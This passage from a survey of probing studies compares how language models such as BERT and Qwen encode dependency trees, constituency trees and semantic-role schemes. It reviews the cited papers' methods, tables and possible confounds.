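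The two tasks also use different data and label sets. The constituents come from OntoNotes, with 30 labels and 1.9 million training examples. The dependencies come from the UD version of the English Web Treebank, with 49 labels and 204,000 examples. The probe's input also narrows the choice of label more in the dependency task. If *room* is given as the head of *from*, almost the only possible relation is the one UD uses for prepositions, whereas the edges of a phrase leave its type more open.

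High scores for constituent labels are also weak evidence of hierarchical structure. When Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline two words of context on either side of each word, it matched ELMo on constituents and reached 80–90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies.

### Constituents before dependencies in BERT's layers

A follow-up looked at where in BERT each kind of information appears. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and computed an expected layer:

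$$\bar{E}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,(S_\ell-S_{\ell-1})}{\sum_{\ell}(S_\ell-S_{\ell-1})}$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the score of the probe that can use every layer up to $\ell$. A task whose score improves mostly in the early layers gets a low value. A second measure averages the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the weight it got from a probe with access to the whole model. On both measures, parts of speech come first in the 24-layer BERT-large, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer model has the same general order.

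The probes used the same mismatched corpora and tasks as before, so their results don't establish that BERT builds phrases first and derives dependencies from them. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, showed how much the choice of examples can matter. They measured the length of each example as the distance between the first and last word that the probe has to consider. In every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. Yet dependencies would have the higher expected layer in a test set with only long dependencies and short names. By varying the lengths, they could rank seven tasks in 196 different ways.

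Slobodkin and colleagues list dependencies, but not constituents, among the tasks whose expected layer rises as longer examples are added. How far dependencies come after constituents therefore depends partly on how many long links the treebank has. SUD has shorter links than UD, which might well put its dependencies in a lower layer. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original probes and concluded that the evidence for a neat sequence of layers is inconclusive.

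*Derivational Probing* (2025) finds a similar order within dependency trees alone. It combines the structural probe with the expected layer and applies them to 50,000 simple sentences annotated by an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT, links inside a subject, an object or a prepositional phrase appear in lower layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. A difference between formalisms cannot explain this order, but the size of the structures or the length of the links may. The same factors could explain why constituent labels, many of which belong to short phrases, appear in lower layers than dependencies.

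### Turning both trees into tags

A fairer design gives the probe the same kind of task for both kinds of tree. *Parsing as Pretraining* (Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues, 2020) converts every tree into a sequence of tags, one per word. A single linear layer predicts each word's tag from that word's vector, and a fixed procedure turns the tags back into a complete tree.

For constituency, each word's tag records how many phrases contain both that word and the next one, written as the change from the previous word's count. The tag also gives the type of the smallest phrase the two words share. For dependencies, the simplest tag gives the position of the word's head relative to the word.

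| Word | Change in shared phrases | Smallest shared phrase | Head, UD | Head, SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | NP | +1 | +1 |
| dog | −1 | S | +2 | +1 |
| has | +1 | VP | +1 | root |
| chased | +1 | VP | root | −1 |
| the | +1 | NP | +1 | +1 |
| cat | −1 | VP | −2 | −2 |
| from | +1 | PP | +2 | −3 |
| the | +1 | NP | +1 | +1 |
| room | – | – | −5 | −2 |

Full tags also contain the name of the dependency relation, or any phrase that consists of a single word.

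The tags have the same format in both formalisms but differ in difficulty. A constituency tag always concerns neighbouring words, while UD's tag for *room* has to refer to a word five places back. A wrong dependency tag usually makes one link wrong, but a wrong constituency count changes every later count, so it can move the end of a phrase far from the word concerned. If *dog* received 0 instead of −1, its noun phrase would run to the end of the sentence.

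Vilares and colleagues reduced the problem of distance by identifying each head by its part of speech. Under UD, the tags for *cat* and *room* would then both give the head as the first verb to the left. But rebuilding the tree requires parts of speech, which they predicted separately, so the result no longer depends on the linear layer alone.

"Parsing as Pretraining" reports a bracketing F1 of 93.5 on the Penn Treebank and an LAS of 78.8 on the English Web Treebank. The 15-point gap can't show that language models encode constituents better than dependencies, because the two scores use different texts and different metrics. The Penn Treebank is available in both constituency and dependency form, so both analyses could have been tested on the same sentences.

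*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) uses a probe that takes a combined representation of two words, which need not be neighbours, and predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both. The Penn Treebank has 28 such types. The correct type is S for *dog* and *room*, and PP for *from* and *room*. Two further tasks cover the boundaries of short phrases and the structure of the complete tree.

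The pair task covers long phrases well but can't detect every difference between trees. In the example, the answer is VP for 17 of the 36 pairs, and all 17 stay VP if the inner verb phrase is removed and its parts attach directly to the outer one. The task would therefore miss one of the two phrases that separate SUD from UD. It would detect the other, because without a separate noun phrase in *from the room*, the answer for *the* and *room* would change from NP to PP. Dependency grammar has no direct counterpart to the task, since the lowest node above two words is another word and has no phrase type to predict.

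### One tagging method in 21 languages

*Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2023) extended the tagging method to 13 UD treebanks and 10 constituency treebanks. It tested multilingual BERT; XLM-RoBERTa, which has a similar architecture but much more training text; and two versions of CANINE, which reads characters instead of word pieces. CANINE-S learned to predict masked word pieces, and CANINE-C to predict characters.

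They ran each model in three conditions: frozen, with random weights, and fine-tuned. In the frozen and random conditions, only the linear layer on top learns, so the random scores show how much that layer can do by itself. The table gives averages over the treebanks, with LAS for dependencies and labelled bracketing F1 for constituents. The dependency scores come from tags that mark the ends of each link with brackets.

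| Model | Dependencies: random, frozen, fine-tuned | Constituents: random, frozen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 18.0, 34.9, 57.5 | 28.2, 60.1, 85.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 17.4, 25.8, 55.1 | 27.8, 49.6, 86.8 |
| CANINE-S | 19.2, 21.1, 34.4 | 27.2, 33.7, 69.0 |
| CANINE-C | 18.9, 13.9, 20.3 | 27.0, 25.4, 58.2 |

The frozen models rank in the same order under both formalisms. Multilingual BERT leads, even though XLM-RoBERTa usually does better in practical use, and CANINE-C on average does worse than a random network. Either kind of tree is therefore enough to find which model's vectors make syntax easiest to recover.

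Because the units differ, Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues compare the share of the random condition's errors that pretraining removes:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\text{frozen}-\text{random}}{100-\text{random}}$$

For multilingual BERT, the scores average 45% for constituents and 21% for dependencies. Much of this gap comes from the choice of languages. Six of the 13 dependency treebanks are in languages absent from the models' pretraining data, such as Skolt Sami and K'iche', while all ten constituency treebanks are in languages included in that data. Without those six, the dependency average rises to about a third. The remaining gap is similar for XLM-RoBERTa, with 31% for constituents and 22% for dependencies.

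Only Basque and Chinese occur in both sets, which allows a closer comparison:

| Language | Model | Errors removed, dependencies | Errors removed, constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | Multilingual BERT | 34% | 36% |
| Basque | XLM-RoBERTa | 29% | 20% |
| Chinese | Multilingual BERT | 35% | 48% |
| Chinese | XLM-RoBERTa | 16% | 41% |

Constituency has a clear advantage in Chinese, but the Chinese constituency treebank has 50,734 sentences and the dependency treebank only 4,997. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues argue that treebank size isn't a primary factor, because larger treebanks did not bring larger error reductions. However, their evidence comes from comparing languages, so it can't rule out an effect within Chinese. In Basque, where the two treebanks are similar in size, constituency has the advantage with one model and dependency with the other.

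The tagging scheme can matter more than the formalism. For Basque, multilingual BERT removes 34% of the errors with bracket tags, 31% with tags based on a parser's steps and 26% with relative positions. That range is wider than the gap between dependencies and constituents. Constituency had only one family of tags at the time of the experiments, so nobody knows how much its scores would change with another.

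The comparison also depends on what score counts as perfect. Even fine-tuned models score well below 100, and they score lower on dependencies than on constituents. If the fine-tuned score replaces 100 in the formula, multilingual BERT covers 46% of the distance for both formalisms in Basque, but in Chinese it still covers more for constituents (58%) than for dependencies (48%).

Constituents might be expected to do better than dependencies because multilingual BERT learns by filling in masked words. Predicting an adjective between a determiner and a noun gives the model practice with the noun phrase as a unit, but shows the link between the adjective and its head less clearly. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found no clear evidence for this hypothesis or for the opposite one, which seems right. The averages favour constituents, but Basque, the closest thing to a matched comparison, does not consistently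 favour them.

### Models that build their own trees

Some experimental language models build a tree as they process a sentence, without training on annotated trees. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) compares three of them. StructFormer and UDGN learn dependency graphs, and GPST learns constituency trees in which every phrase has two parts. The English versions have about 15 million parameters each and learned from about 100 million words, so large models may behave differently.

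StructFormer bears most directly on the choice of formalism. Its parser predicts a distance between each pair of neighbouring words and a height for each word. The distances alone determine a constituency tree. The heights indicate which word should govern which, so adding them produces a dependency graph. The same internal numbers therefore support both descriptions, much as one constituency tree supports both UD and SUD, depending on which words are chosen as heads. Whether StructFormer is said to have dependencies or constituents depends on which output its users prefer to read.

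None of the three models was best on every measure. GPST was the most consistent across the tests and handled long-distance relations best in artificial languages made of nested brackets. Constituency trees may not be the only reason for these results, because GPST also differs from the other two models in its architecture and training objective, and it generates text from left to right while they fill in masked words.

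All three models also produced noticeably different trees when Arps and colleagues retrained them on the same data from different random starting points, so a preference measured on one trained copy might not hold for another. The size of this variation is hard to compare across formalisms because Arps and colleagues measured agreement between copies by UAS for the dependency models and by F1 for GPST.

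## Three role-labelling schemes on the same text

Studies of dependency and constituency trees rarely use the same sentences for both. UD and SUD can share a text, but their trees differ in height. Semantic role labels, which record who did what to whom, avoid both problems. A few corpora have several sets of these labels on the same words, and the probe has no tree to fit. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) used one English and one German corpus of this kind to test whether annotation alone can change a probing result.

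### PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet

A semantic role is the part that a phrase plays in the event a verb describes. The verb is the predicate, and the phrases are its arguments. Hartmann, Mújdricza-Maydt and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing SRL Frameworks with Automatic Training Data Expansion*, show all three sets of labels on a German sentence that means *Sales rose by 14% to 1.9 billion*:

| Scheme | *rose* (*steigen*) | *Sales* | *by 14%* | *to 1.9 billion* |
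|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | steigen.1 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| VerbNet | steigen-3 | Patient | Extent | Goal |
| FrameNet | Change position on a scale | Item | Difference | Final value |

PropBank numbers the arguments. A0 is the most agent-like argument, and A1 is the one most affected by the event. The meaning of higher numbers depends on the verb. The labels follow syntax closely but not perfectly. For example, *Sales* is the subject here but gets A1, because sales undergo the rise rather than cause it.

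VerbNet has about 30 named roles with the same definitions for every verb. For English, it also sorts verbs into classes by the sentence patterns they allow. FrameNet starts from types of situation, called frames, and gives each frame its own roles. The frame for buying, for example, has a Buyer, a Seller and Money. Mújdricza-Maydt, Hartmann and colleagues report in *Combining Semantic Annotation of Word Sense & Semantic Roles* that one FrameNet release had 8,884 different role labels.

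The schemes therefore differ in how much the verb narrows down the label. Almost any verb can take an A1, but only a verb whose frame includes a Buyer role can take a Buyer.

### A linear probe with learned layer weights

The English corpus contains 23,900 arguments with PropBank labels. SemLink, an existing resource, maps these labels to VerbNet and FrameNet, so only the labels differ between schemes. The probe takes frozen multilingual BERT's vectors for a predicate and one of its arguments and predicts the argument's role. It gets no other information about the verb's sense.

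Each vector is a weighted average over the model's layers:

$$\bar{\mathbf{e}}=\gamma\sum_{l}a_l\,\mathbf{e}^{l},\qquad a_l>0,\quad \sum_l a_l=1$$

Here $\mathbf{e}^{l}$ is the word's vector at layer $l$, $a_l$ is that layer's weight and $\gamma$ is an overall scale. The probe learns the weights during training, with one set for predicates and another for arguments. A single linear layer then gives every role $y$ a score, and the highest score wins:

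$$\text{score}(y)=\mathbf{u}_y\cdot\bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{pred}}+\mathbf{v}_y\cdot\bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{arg}}$$

where $\mathbf{u}_y$ and $\mathbf{v}_y$ are learned vectors. Because the two terms are added, the predicate can only raise or lower a role for all of its arguments alike. Under FrameNet, a verb of buying can raise Buyer, Seller and Money together, and the argument's vector then has to pick one of the three. Under PropBank, the same few labels suit most verbs, so the verb's identity is less useful. We would therefore expect the scheme to affect the predicate's layer weights more than the argument's.

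Kuznetsov and Gurevych summarise each set of weights by its centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by $a_l$. Very different weights can have the same centre, so they also compare whole sets of weights using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_l p_l\log\frac{p_l}{q_l}$$

$P$ holds the layer weights from a role probe and $Q$ those from a probe for a simpler task, called an anchor task. The divergence is zero if the weights are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model has three layers and a role probe weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its divergence is 0.03 from a word-identity probe with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but 0.27 from a syntax probe with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The role probe therefore counts as closer to word identity. The anchor tasks include identifying a word, its dictionary form, its part of speech, and the dependency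 relation between two given words.

### The same arguments but different predicates

The table gives the number of role labels in each scheme and the probes' accuracy, with accuracy on an untrained copy of the model in brackets.

| Scheme | Labels, English | Accuracy, English | Labels, German | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 0.96 (0.67) | 10 | 0.71 (0.49) |
| VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 (0.47) | 29 | 0.73 (0.30) |
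| FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 (0.18) | 300 | 0.59 (0.10) |

These are the best scores on development data over 20 rounds of training, so they are probably slightly too high. In English, FrameNet has almost 38 times as many labels as PropBank but scores only four points lower. Pretraining removes 88% of the untrained model's errors for PropBank, 89% for VerbNet and 90% for FrameNet, so by that measure the English probes do about equally well on all three schemes.

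The number of labels probably matters so little because the verb rules out most of them. Hartmann and colleagues counted the roles that remain possible in the German corpus once the verb's sense is known. For cases already seen in training, an average of 1.67 roles remained for PropBank and VerbNet and 1.79 for FrameNet.

The layer weights do differ. The next table compares their centres of gravity with those of the anchor tasks.

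| Probe | Centre, English | Centre, German |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| Dictionary form | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Part of speech | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Dependency relation, head | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| Dependency relation, dependent | 5.57 | 5.99 |
| PropBank, predicate | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| VerbNet, predicate | 4.28 | 5.24 |
| FrameNet, predicate | 4.36 | 5.13 |
| PropBank, argument | 6.11 | 6.12 |
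| VerbNet, argument | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet, argument | 6.16 | 5.75 |

In English, the argument centres of the three schemes are almost the same, and all three sets of argument weights are close, as measured by divergence, to those for parts of speech and dependency relations. The predicate weights differ by scheme: PropBank's are close to the dependency probe's, while those of VerbNet and FrameNet are closest to the word-identity and dictionary-form probes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's explanation is that VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles through groups of verbs with related meanings. To predict such a role, the probe has to identify the verb's group, and the lower layers apparently contain that information.

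They also suggest that VerbNet's predicate weights lean more towards syntax than FrameNet's, because VerbNet's classes are partly grammatical. The centres don't support this, since VerbNet's is slightly lower.

A researcher using only PropBank labels would have concluded that role information sits near syntax for both the predicate and the argument, whereas FrameNet labels on the same sentences would have led them to separate the two. Tenney, Das and Pavlick used PropBank labels when they placed semantic roles after dependencies in BERT's layers, so part of that ordering may be due to the choice of labels.

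A further experiment suggests why the argument weights hardly change. Kuznetsov and Gurevych also probed semantic proto-roles, which replace role names with ratings of 11 properties, such as whether the argument acted on purpose. These ratings come from a separate English dataset, so the results aren't part of the controlled comparison. For some properties, mostly those typical of subjects, the argument weights resembled those of the dependency probe. The probe may also be relying mainly on the argument's grammatical position under all three role schemes.

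The proto-role results also depend heavily on the choice of score. In an earlier draft, Kuznetsov and Gurevych reported the mean squared error and found no clear difference between agent-like and patient-like properties. The published version reports the share of variance explained, which is higher for the agent-like properties. The property of whether the argument was destroyed has the second-lowest error of the 11 properties but also the lowest share of variance explained, 0.11. Its ratings presumably vary so little that even a poor probe makes small errors.

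### German PropBank labels made from frames

In German, PropBank's predicate weights no longer resemble those of the dependency probe. Their centre is 0.83 layers below the dependency probe's centre for heads, and close to the centres for word identity, VerbNet and FrameNet. PropBank's labels were produced in opposite ways in the two languages.

Annotators assigned PropBank roles to the English text directly, and SemLink mapped them to the other schemes. The German labels began as frames in SALSA, a corpus that adds FrameNet-style annotation to a German treebank. *Adding nominal spice to SALSA* (Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and colleagues, 2012) describes the corpus. The organisers of a 2009 shared task converted about 18,500 SALSA annotations to PropBank style semi-automatically. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the conversion made each frame of a verb a separate numbered sense. It labelled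 agent-like roles A0 and patient-like roles A1, and numbered the others up to A9.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych think this history explains the result. The German numbers are consistent within a frame, so verbs in the frame for changes on a scale should all use the same number for the amount of change. A probe that identifies the frame can then predict the number. English PropBank assigns its numbers verb by verb, so identifying a group of verbs helps less. The difference is one of degree, because English annotators also tried to number the roles of similar verbs consistently.

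This explanation is plausible but not the only one. In absolute terms, PropBank's predicate centre fell by only 0.29 layers between English and German, while those of VerbNet and FrameNet rose by 0.96 and 0.77. Kuznetsov and Gurevych rule out word order and case marking as likely causes because the other tasks show no comparable difference between the languages, apart from a general shift to deeper layers in German. But the corpora also differ in size and in their choice of verbs:

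- The German corpus has only 5,500 arguments, less than a quarter of the English number.
- Mújdricza-Maydt and colleagues built most of it from 210 frequent verbs with several senses each, taking at most 15 training sentences per verb.

Both differences could make the verb's identity more useful to the probe, regardless of where the labels came from. The word-identity and dependency tasks can't rule this out, because they use far more of the words in each corpus. Kuznetsov and Gurevych could test this by retraining the English probe on a sample of the same size and kind.

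Hartmann and colleagues' experiments also complicate the idea that German PropBank behaves like FrameNet. They trained a role-labelling system on the German corpus, once with the correct verb senses supplied and once with senses it had to predict:

| Scheme | F1, correct senses | F1, predicted senses |
|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| VerbNet | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| FrameNet | 64.7 | 52.8 |

PropBank's senses in this corpus come from FrameNet's frames, and the system predicted both about equally well. If the numbered roles depended heavily on the frame, wrong senses should have lowered PropBank's score nearly as much as FrameNet's, but they lowered it by only one point, compared with 12 for FrameNet. The numbered labels are clearly not just renamed FrameNet roles, though the frames may still have influenced the numbering enough to shift the probe's layer weights.

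Annotators assigned the German VerbNet labels by hand, using word senses from a lexical database because German has no equivalent of VerbNet's verb classes. The predicate weights are still close to those for word identity, as in English, so verb classes can't explain the similarity in German. A simpler explanation is that many VerbNet roles depend on the verb by definition. For example, the subject of *see* is an Experiencer, while the subject of *give* is an Agent.

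Kuznetsov and Gurevych recommend that probing studies always name both the scheme and its implementation. The same advice applies to syntax. Some SUD treebanks are conversions of UD, while native speakers drew or corrected the trees in AfriSUD. A probe could give different results on the two kinds of treebank, even with the same languages and models.

### Layer weights as evidence

The layer weights are indirect evidence of where a model stores information. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, list Kuznetsov and Gurevych's study among those that rely on these weights. They object that a layer may get a large weight merely because its vectors are short. In XLNet, a model related to BERT, the input layer's vectors are far shorter than those of the other layers, so a large weight there doesn't mean that the layer is especially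 informative.

In BERT, vector lengths are nearly the same across layers, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences might matter. The objection is weaker for a comparison between schemes, because all three probes use the same vectors. Differences in length could shift every centre of gravity, but they don't by themselves explain why PropBank's predicate differs from FrameNet's.

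A more serious worry is that the weights may be nearly flat. Even if no layer had more than twice the weight of any other, the centre could move by about one layer, nearly as much as the gap between PropBank's and VerbNet's predicates in English.

Equal weights would put the centre at 5.5 or 6, depending on whether the input layer counts. The centres for PropBank's English predicate (5.47) and the dependency probe (5.36 and 5.57) are close to that. The two probes may resemble each other partly because neither gives any layer much more weight than the others, and two nearly equal sets of weights would also have a low divergence.

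Neighbouring layers also contain much of the same information, since each layer of a transformer adds to the vector from the layer below. Quite different weights can therefore work about equally well. Kuznetsov and Gurevych give one centre for each probe and no measure of how much it varies between training runs, so it's hard to say which differences are reliable. A gap of more than one layer may well be reliable, but the gap of 0.08 between VerbNet and FrameNet is probably noise. Probing each layer separately, as Fayyaz and colleagues recommend, would be a more direct test.

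The number of labels could also affect the weights. The linear layer has 1,536 parameters for each label, or 7,680 for PropBank and 290,304 for FrameNet in English. A larger probe can memorise more verbs, which might lead it to give more weight to the layers where words are easiest to identify. VerbNet is evidence against this as the main explanation, because it has far fewer labels than FrameNet but nearly the same predicate centre.

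The anchor task for syntax also depends on an annotation scheme. The English probe learned the dependency labels of the 2009 shared task, which differ from UD labels in their names and head rules. "Near syntax" here means near that scheme, and UD labels might have produced different weights.

The layer positions may not carry over to other models. *A Matter of Framing* covers only multilingual BERT. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which tests decoders, the best layer for predicting roles was about the eleventh of 12 in GPT-2 Small (92% of the depth) and the fourth of 12 in Pythia-160M (33%). Across five models from these two families, it ranged from 17% to 92%. A one-layer difference between schemes in multilingual BERT is therefore weak evidence of where a difference would appear in a current model, or how large it would be.

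## Sentences that the probe's training scheme treats alike

The trees of generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, are awkward probe targets. They have more nodes than the sentence has words, including silent elements for which a language model has no vector. Annotating them by hand is slow and expensive, and generative linguists disagree about many of them.

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, gets around these obstacles through her choice of test sentences. She trains an ordinary structural probe on dependency trees and then applies it to pairs of sentences that have the same dependency tree but different generative trees. If the probe recovered only the dependency tree, it would put the words equally far apart in both sentences. A consistent difference in distance, in the direction that generative grammar predicts, would suggest that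 the model encodes some of the extra structure.

### Raising and control

*They seemed to annoy him* and *They wanted to annoy him* look alike, but the subject of *wanted* refers to people who do both the wanting and the annoying, while the subject of *seemed* refers to people who only do the annoying. English speakers accept *There seemed to be a mouse in the house* but reject *There wanted to be a mouse in the house* because *wanted* needs a subject that can want something.

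Linguists call *seem* a raising verb because, in the generative analysis, its subject starts in the lower clause and rises into the main one. *Want* is a control verb. Its subject stays in the main clause and determines the reference of PRO, a silent subject in the lower clause.

In the analysis that Kennedy adopts, the two verbs also take complements of different sizes. A raising verb takes a tense phrase (TP), which here begins with *to*. A control verb takes a complementizer phrase (CP), which is a TP inside one more layer:

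```
They seemed      [TP to annoy him]
They wanted  [CP [TP PRO to annoy him]]
```

The extra layer separates *they* from every word of the lower clause, so the distances from *they* to *to*, *annoy* and *him* should be longer after *wanted*. The distance between *annoy* and *him* should stay the same.

The two sentences have identical dependency trees in UD. *They* and *annoy* depend on the main verb, and *to* and *him* depend on *annoy*. UD labels the lower clause `xcomp` in both cases, meaning a clause whose subject has to come from the clause above. UD's optional enhanced layer links the lower verb to its understood subject after both kinds of verb. SUD makes *to* the head of *annoy* in both sentences, so the trees match there too.

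### Longer distances after control verbs

Kennedy used six raising verbs (*appeared*, *seemed*, *happened*, *began*, *continued* and *tended*) and six control verbs (*wanted*, *expected*, *wished*, *liked*, *hated* and *promised*). Combining them with pronoun subjects, 61 lower verbs and suitable objects gave 33,120 sentences. She tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The probes were trained on Penn Treebank dependencies, and she used each model's best layer.

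| Word pair | Tree distance | Probe distance, control | Probe distance, raising | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *they*, *annoy* | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 | < 0.001 |
| *they*, *to* | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 0.035 |
| *they*, *him* | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 | < 0.001 |
| *annoy*, *him* | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

All three predicted differences appear, and the baseline pair shows none. The effects are small, about a fifth of a link for the lower verb and its object and about an eighth for *to*. Kennedy's regression gives a larger effect of 0.48 for the object, but that figure applies to words with no distance between them in the sentence. At the actual distances of four and five words, it implies effects of about 0.24 and 0.18.

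Kennedy dropped a word pair whenever the probe's tree got the relevant links wrong, which removed about 12% of the distances. This filter could have biased the comparison, because it selects distances using those same distances. It more likely hid part of the effect than created it, because it removed slightly more raising sentences, and a sentence can fail the filter when its subject is so close to the lower verb that the probe links the two directly.

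The result for *to* is harder to explain. In the generative tree, *to* sits below the extra layer, so it should move away from *they* as much as *annoy* does. But the difference was significant in only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and RoBERTa-large, while for the verb and the object it was significant in every model except the larger GPT-2. Kennedy suspects that a word with almost no meaning of its own encodes structure differently, and she knows of no syntactic theory that would put the size difference below *to*. She required all three pairs to show the effect before rejecting chance, so most of the models fail her test individually, although the pooled data pass it.

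### What equal tree distances leave open

The distance that a probe predicts has two parts:

$$\text{probe distance}=\text{tree distance}+\text{error}$$

If two sentences have equal tree distances, any difference between their probe distances is a difference in error. This difference can't come from the training target, but it may come from something other than syntax. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probe errors depend on how far apart the words are in the sentence, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that the errors depend on the meanings of the heads.

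Kennedy's word pairs are equally far apart in both conditions, which controls for sentence distance. Her regression also treats the twelve main verbs as samples from two larger classes, so one odd verb is unlikely to have produced the result. But it can't separate the size of the complement from anything else that distinguishes the classes. All six control verbs describe a person's attitude or commitment, while the raising verbs describe appearances, chance or the course of an event. Kennedy replies that nobody should try to separate syntax entirely from meaning. She accepts that the longer distances may reflect the additional role that a control verb gives its subject, rather than its larger complement. Her position is reasonable, but it makes the result weaker evidence for one particular tree.

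Raising verbs also resemble auxiliaries. *They began to annoy him* is close in meaning to *They annoyed him*. In the training trees, an auxiliary depends on its verb, so *they* and *annoy* are one link apart in *They will annoy him*. If a model represents *seemed to* a little like *will*, the probe will put *they* and *annoy* between one and two links apart. The measured distance of 1.82 is in that range, and the distances to *to* and *him* should shrink for the same reason. This account predicts the same three differences as the generative account and has the same problem with *to*.

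Training the probe on SUD would help separate the two explanations. SUD attaches the subject to the auxiliary, just as it attaches *they* to *wanted*, so a higher verb's resemblance to an auxiliary would no longer bring the subject closer to the lower verb. If the gap remained under SUD, it would be better evidence that complement size matters.

Verbs that allow both analyses would also help. *Promise* is a control verb in *He promised to win* and a raising verb in *The match promised to be exciting*. The two sentences share a verb, although their subjects differ. Kennedy concedes that linguists dispute whether *begin* and *continue* are raising verbs. All her subjects refer to people, so her sentences don't require the raising analysis.

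### Three sizes of clause

Her other 2025 paper, *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, uses questions in which the complement has three possible sizes. The questions involve phases, a concept from Chomsky's Minimalist Program. In phase theory, the grammar builds a sentence in chunks, and once a chunk is complete, only its edge remains accessible. A question word that starts as the object of the lower verb therefore has to stop at each edge on its way to the front. The phases in English are the CP and the vP, a layer of the verb phrase that introduces the subject.

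| Complement | Example | Phase boundaries that *what* crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | *What did she see him eat?* | 1 |
| Infinitival | *What did she expect him to eat?* | 2 |
| Finite | *What did she think he ate?* | 3 |

The main clause contributes one boundary in each sentence. The infinitival clause adds its own vP, and the finite clause adds a vP and a CP. According to Kennedy's summary, the probe distance between *what* and *eat* grows with the size of the complement.

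That pair of words is well chosen because *what* is the object of the lower verb in all three sentences, so the tree distance is 1 under both UD and SUD. The two words are also equally far apart in the word order of the bare and finite questions. However, the probe may sometimes attach *what* to the main verb, which would put it two links from *eat*. If the probe made that mistake more often in finite questions, the average distance would rise there even if there were no phases.

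Yuanhao Chen and Peter Chin took up the same questions in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They generated 1,000 sets of three questions from 15 main verbs and 20 lower verbs, and tested 13 decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained a probe on the UD English Web Treebank for every layer of each model. Instead of *what* and *eat*, they measured the distance from *what* to *him* and the distance from *him* to *eat*. (In the finite question these words are *he* and *ate*.)

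The table shows how the distances differ from those in the bare question. Each range covers the 13 models' medians over the layers with a significant effect.

| Word pair | Finite minus bare | Infinitival minus bare |
|---|---|---|
| *what*, *him* | +0.10 to +0.50 | weaker, and clearly positive in 10 models |
| *him*, *eat* | −0.29 to −0.10 | +0.08 to +0.31 |

The second row is their main finding. In most layers of all 13 models, subject and verb are closer together in a finite clause than in a bare one, and farther apart in an infinitival clause. Chen and Chin argue that no simpler account predicts both differences. Tree distance predicts neither, because they take it to be 1 in every condition. Sentence distance can explain the infinitival result, because *to* comes between *him* and *eat*, but not the finite one, because the words are neighbours in both the finite and the bare question.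 And if more structure always meant more distance, subject and verb wouldn't be closest in the finite clause.

They also checked whether the main verb's meaning is responsible by using *expect* with both kinds of clause: *What did she expect he ate?* and *What did she expect him to eat?* In all 13 models, subject and verb were again farther apart in the infinitival clause than in the finite one, by 0.19 to 0.39. But the control confirms only this difference between the clauses. In four of the models, subject and verb in the finite clause were no longer closer together than in the bare baseline, and the median difference was slightly positive. Chen and Chin attribute this to *expect* being a less typical verb for finite complements.

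### Where UD attaches *him*

The whole argument depends on a tree distance of 1 between *him* and *eat* in *expect him to eat*, which requires *him* to be the subject of *eat*. But the Universal Dependencies guideline for such clauses, *xcomp*, attaches both *them* and *change* to *expect* in *We expect them to change their minds*. On the same analysis, *him* and *eat* are two links apart.

The treebank that trained the probes contains many such trees. In *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations*, an issue on the treebank's tracker, tzshi (2018) counted 903 matches for a verb followed by an object and then an `xcomp`. One contributor judged this analysis correct for *make* and *let*, two of the four main verbs in the bare questions. Another gave *they believe that to be true* the same structure. Contributors later agreed to label the object of *allow* as an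 indirect object, but it still attaches to the main verb, so the distance remains 2.

Finite clauses are different. Universal Dependencies uses *ccomp* for clauses with their own subject, as in *He says you like to swim*. In *think he ate*, *he* depends on *ate*, so the two words are one link apart.

The `xcomp` guideline has no example with the other two bare verbs, *see* and *watch*, but its definition fits them because the object of the main verb determines who eats. The next table assumes that they have the same analysis as *make* and *let*. The SUD rows use the same attachments, with *to* as the head of *eat*.

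| Word pair | Trees | Bare | Infinitival | Finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *him*, *eat* | as Chen and Chin assume | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *him*, *eat* | UD guidelines | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *him*, *eat* | SUD | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| *what*, *him* | as Chen and Chin assume | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *what*, *him* | UD guidelines | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *what*, *him* | SUD | 3 | 4 | 2 |

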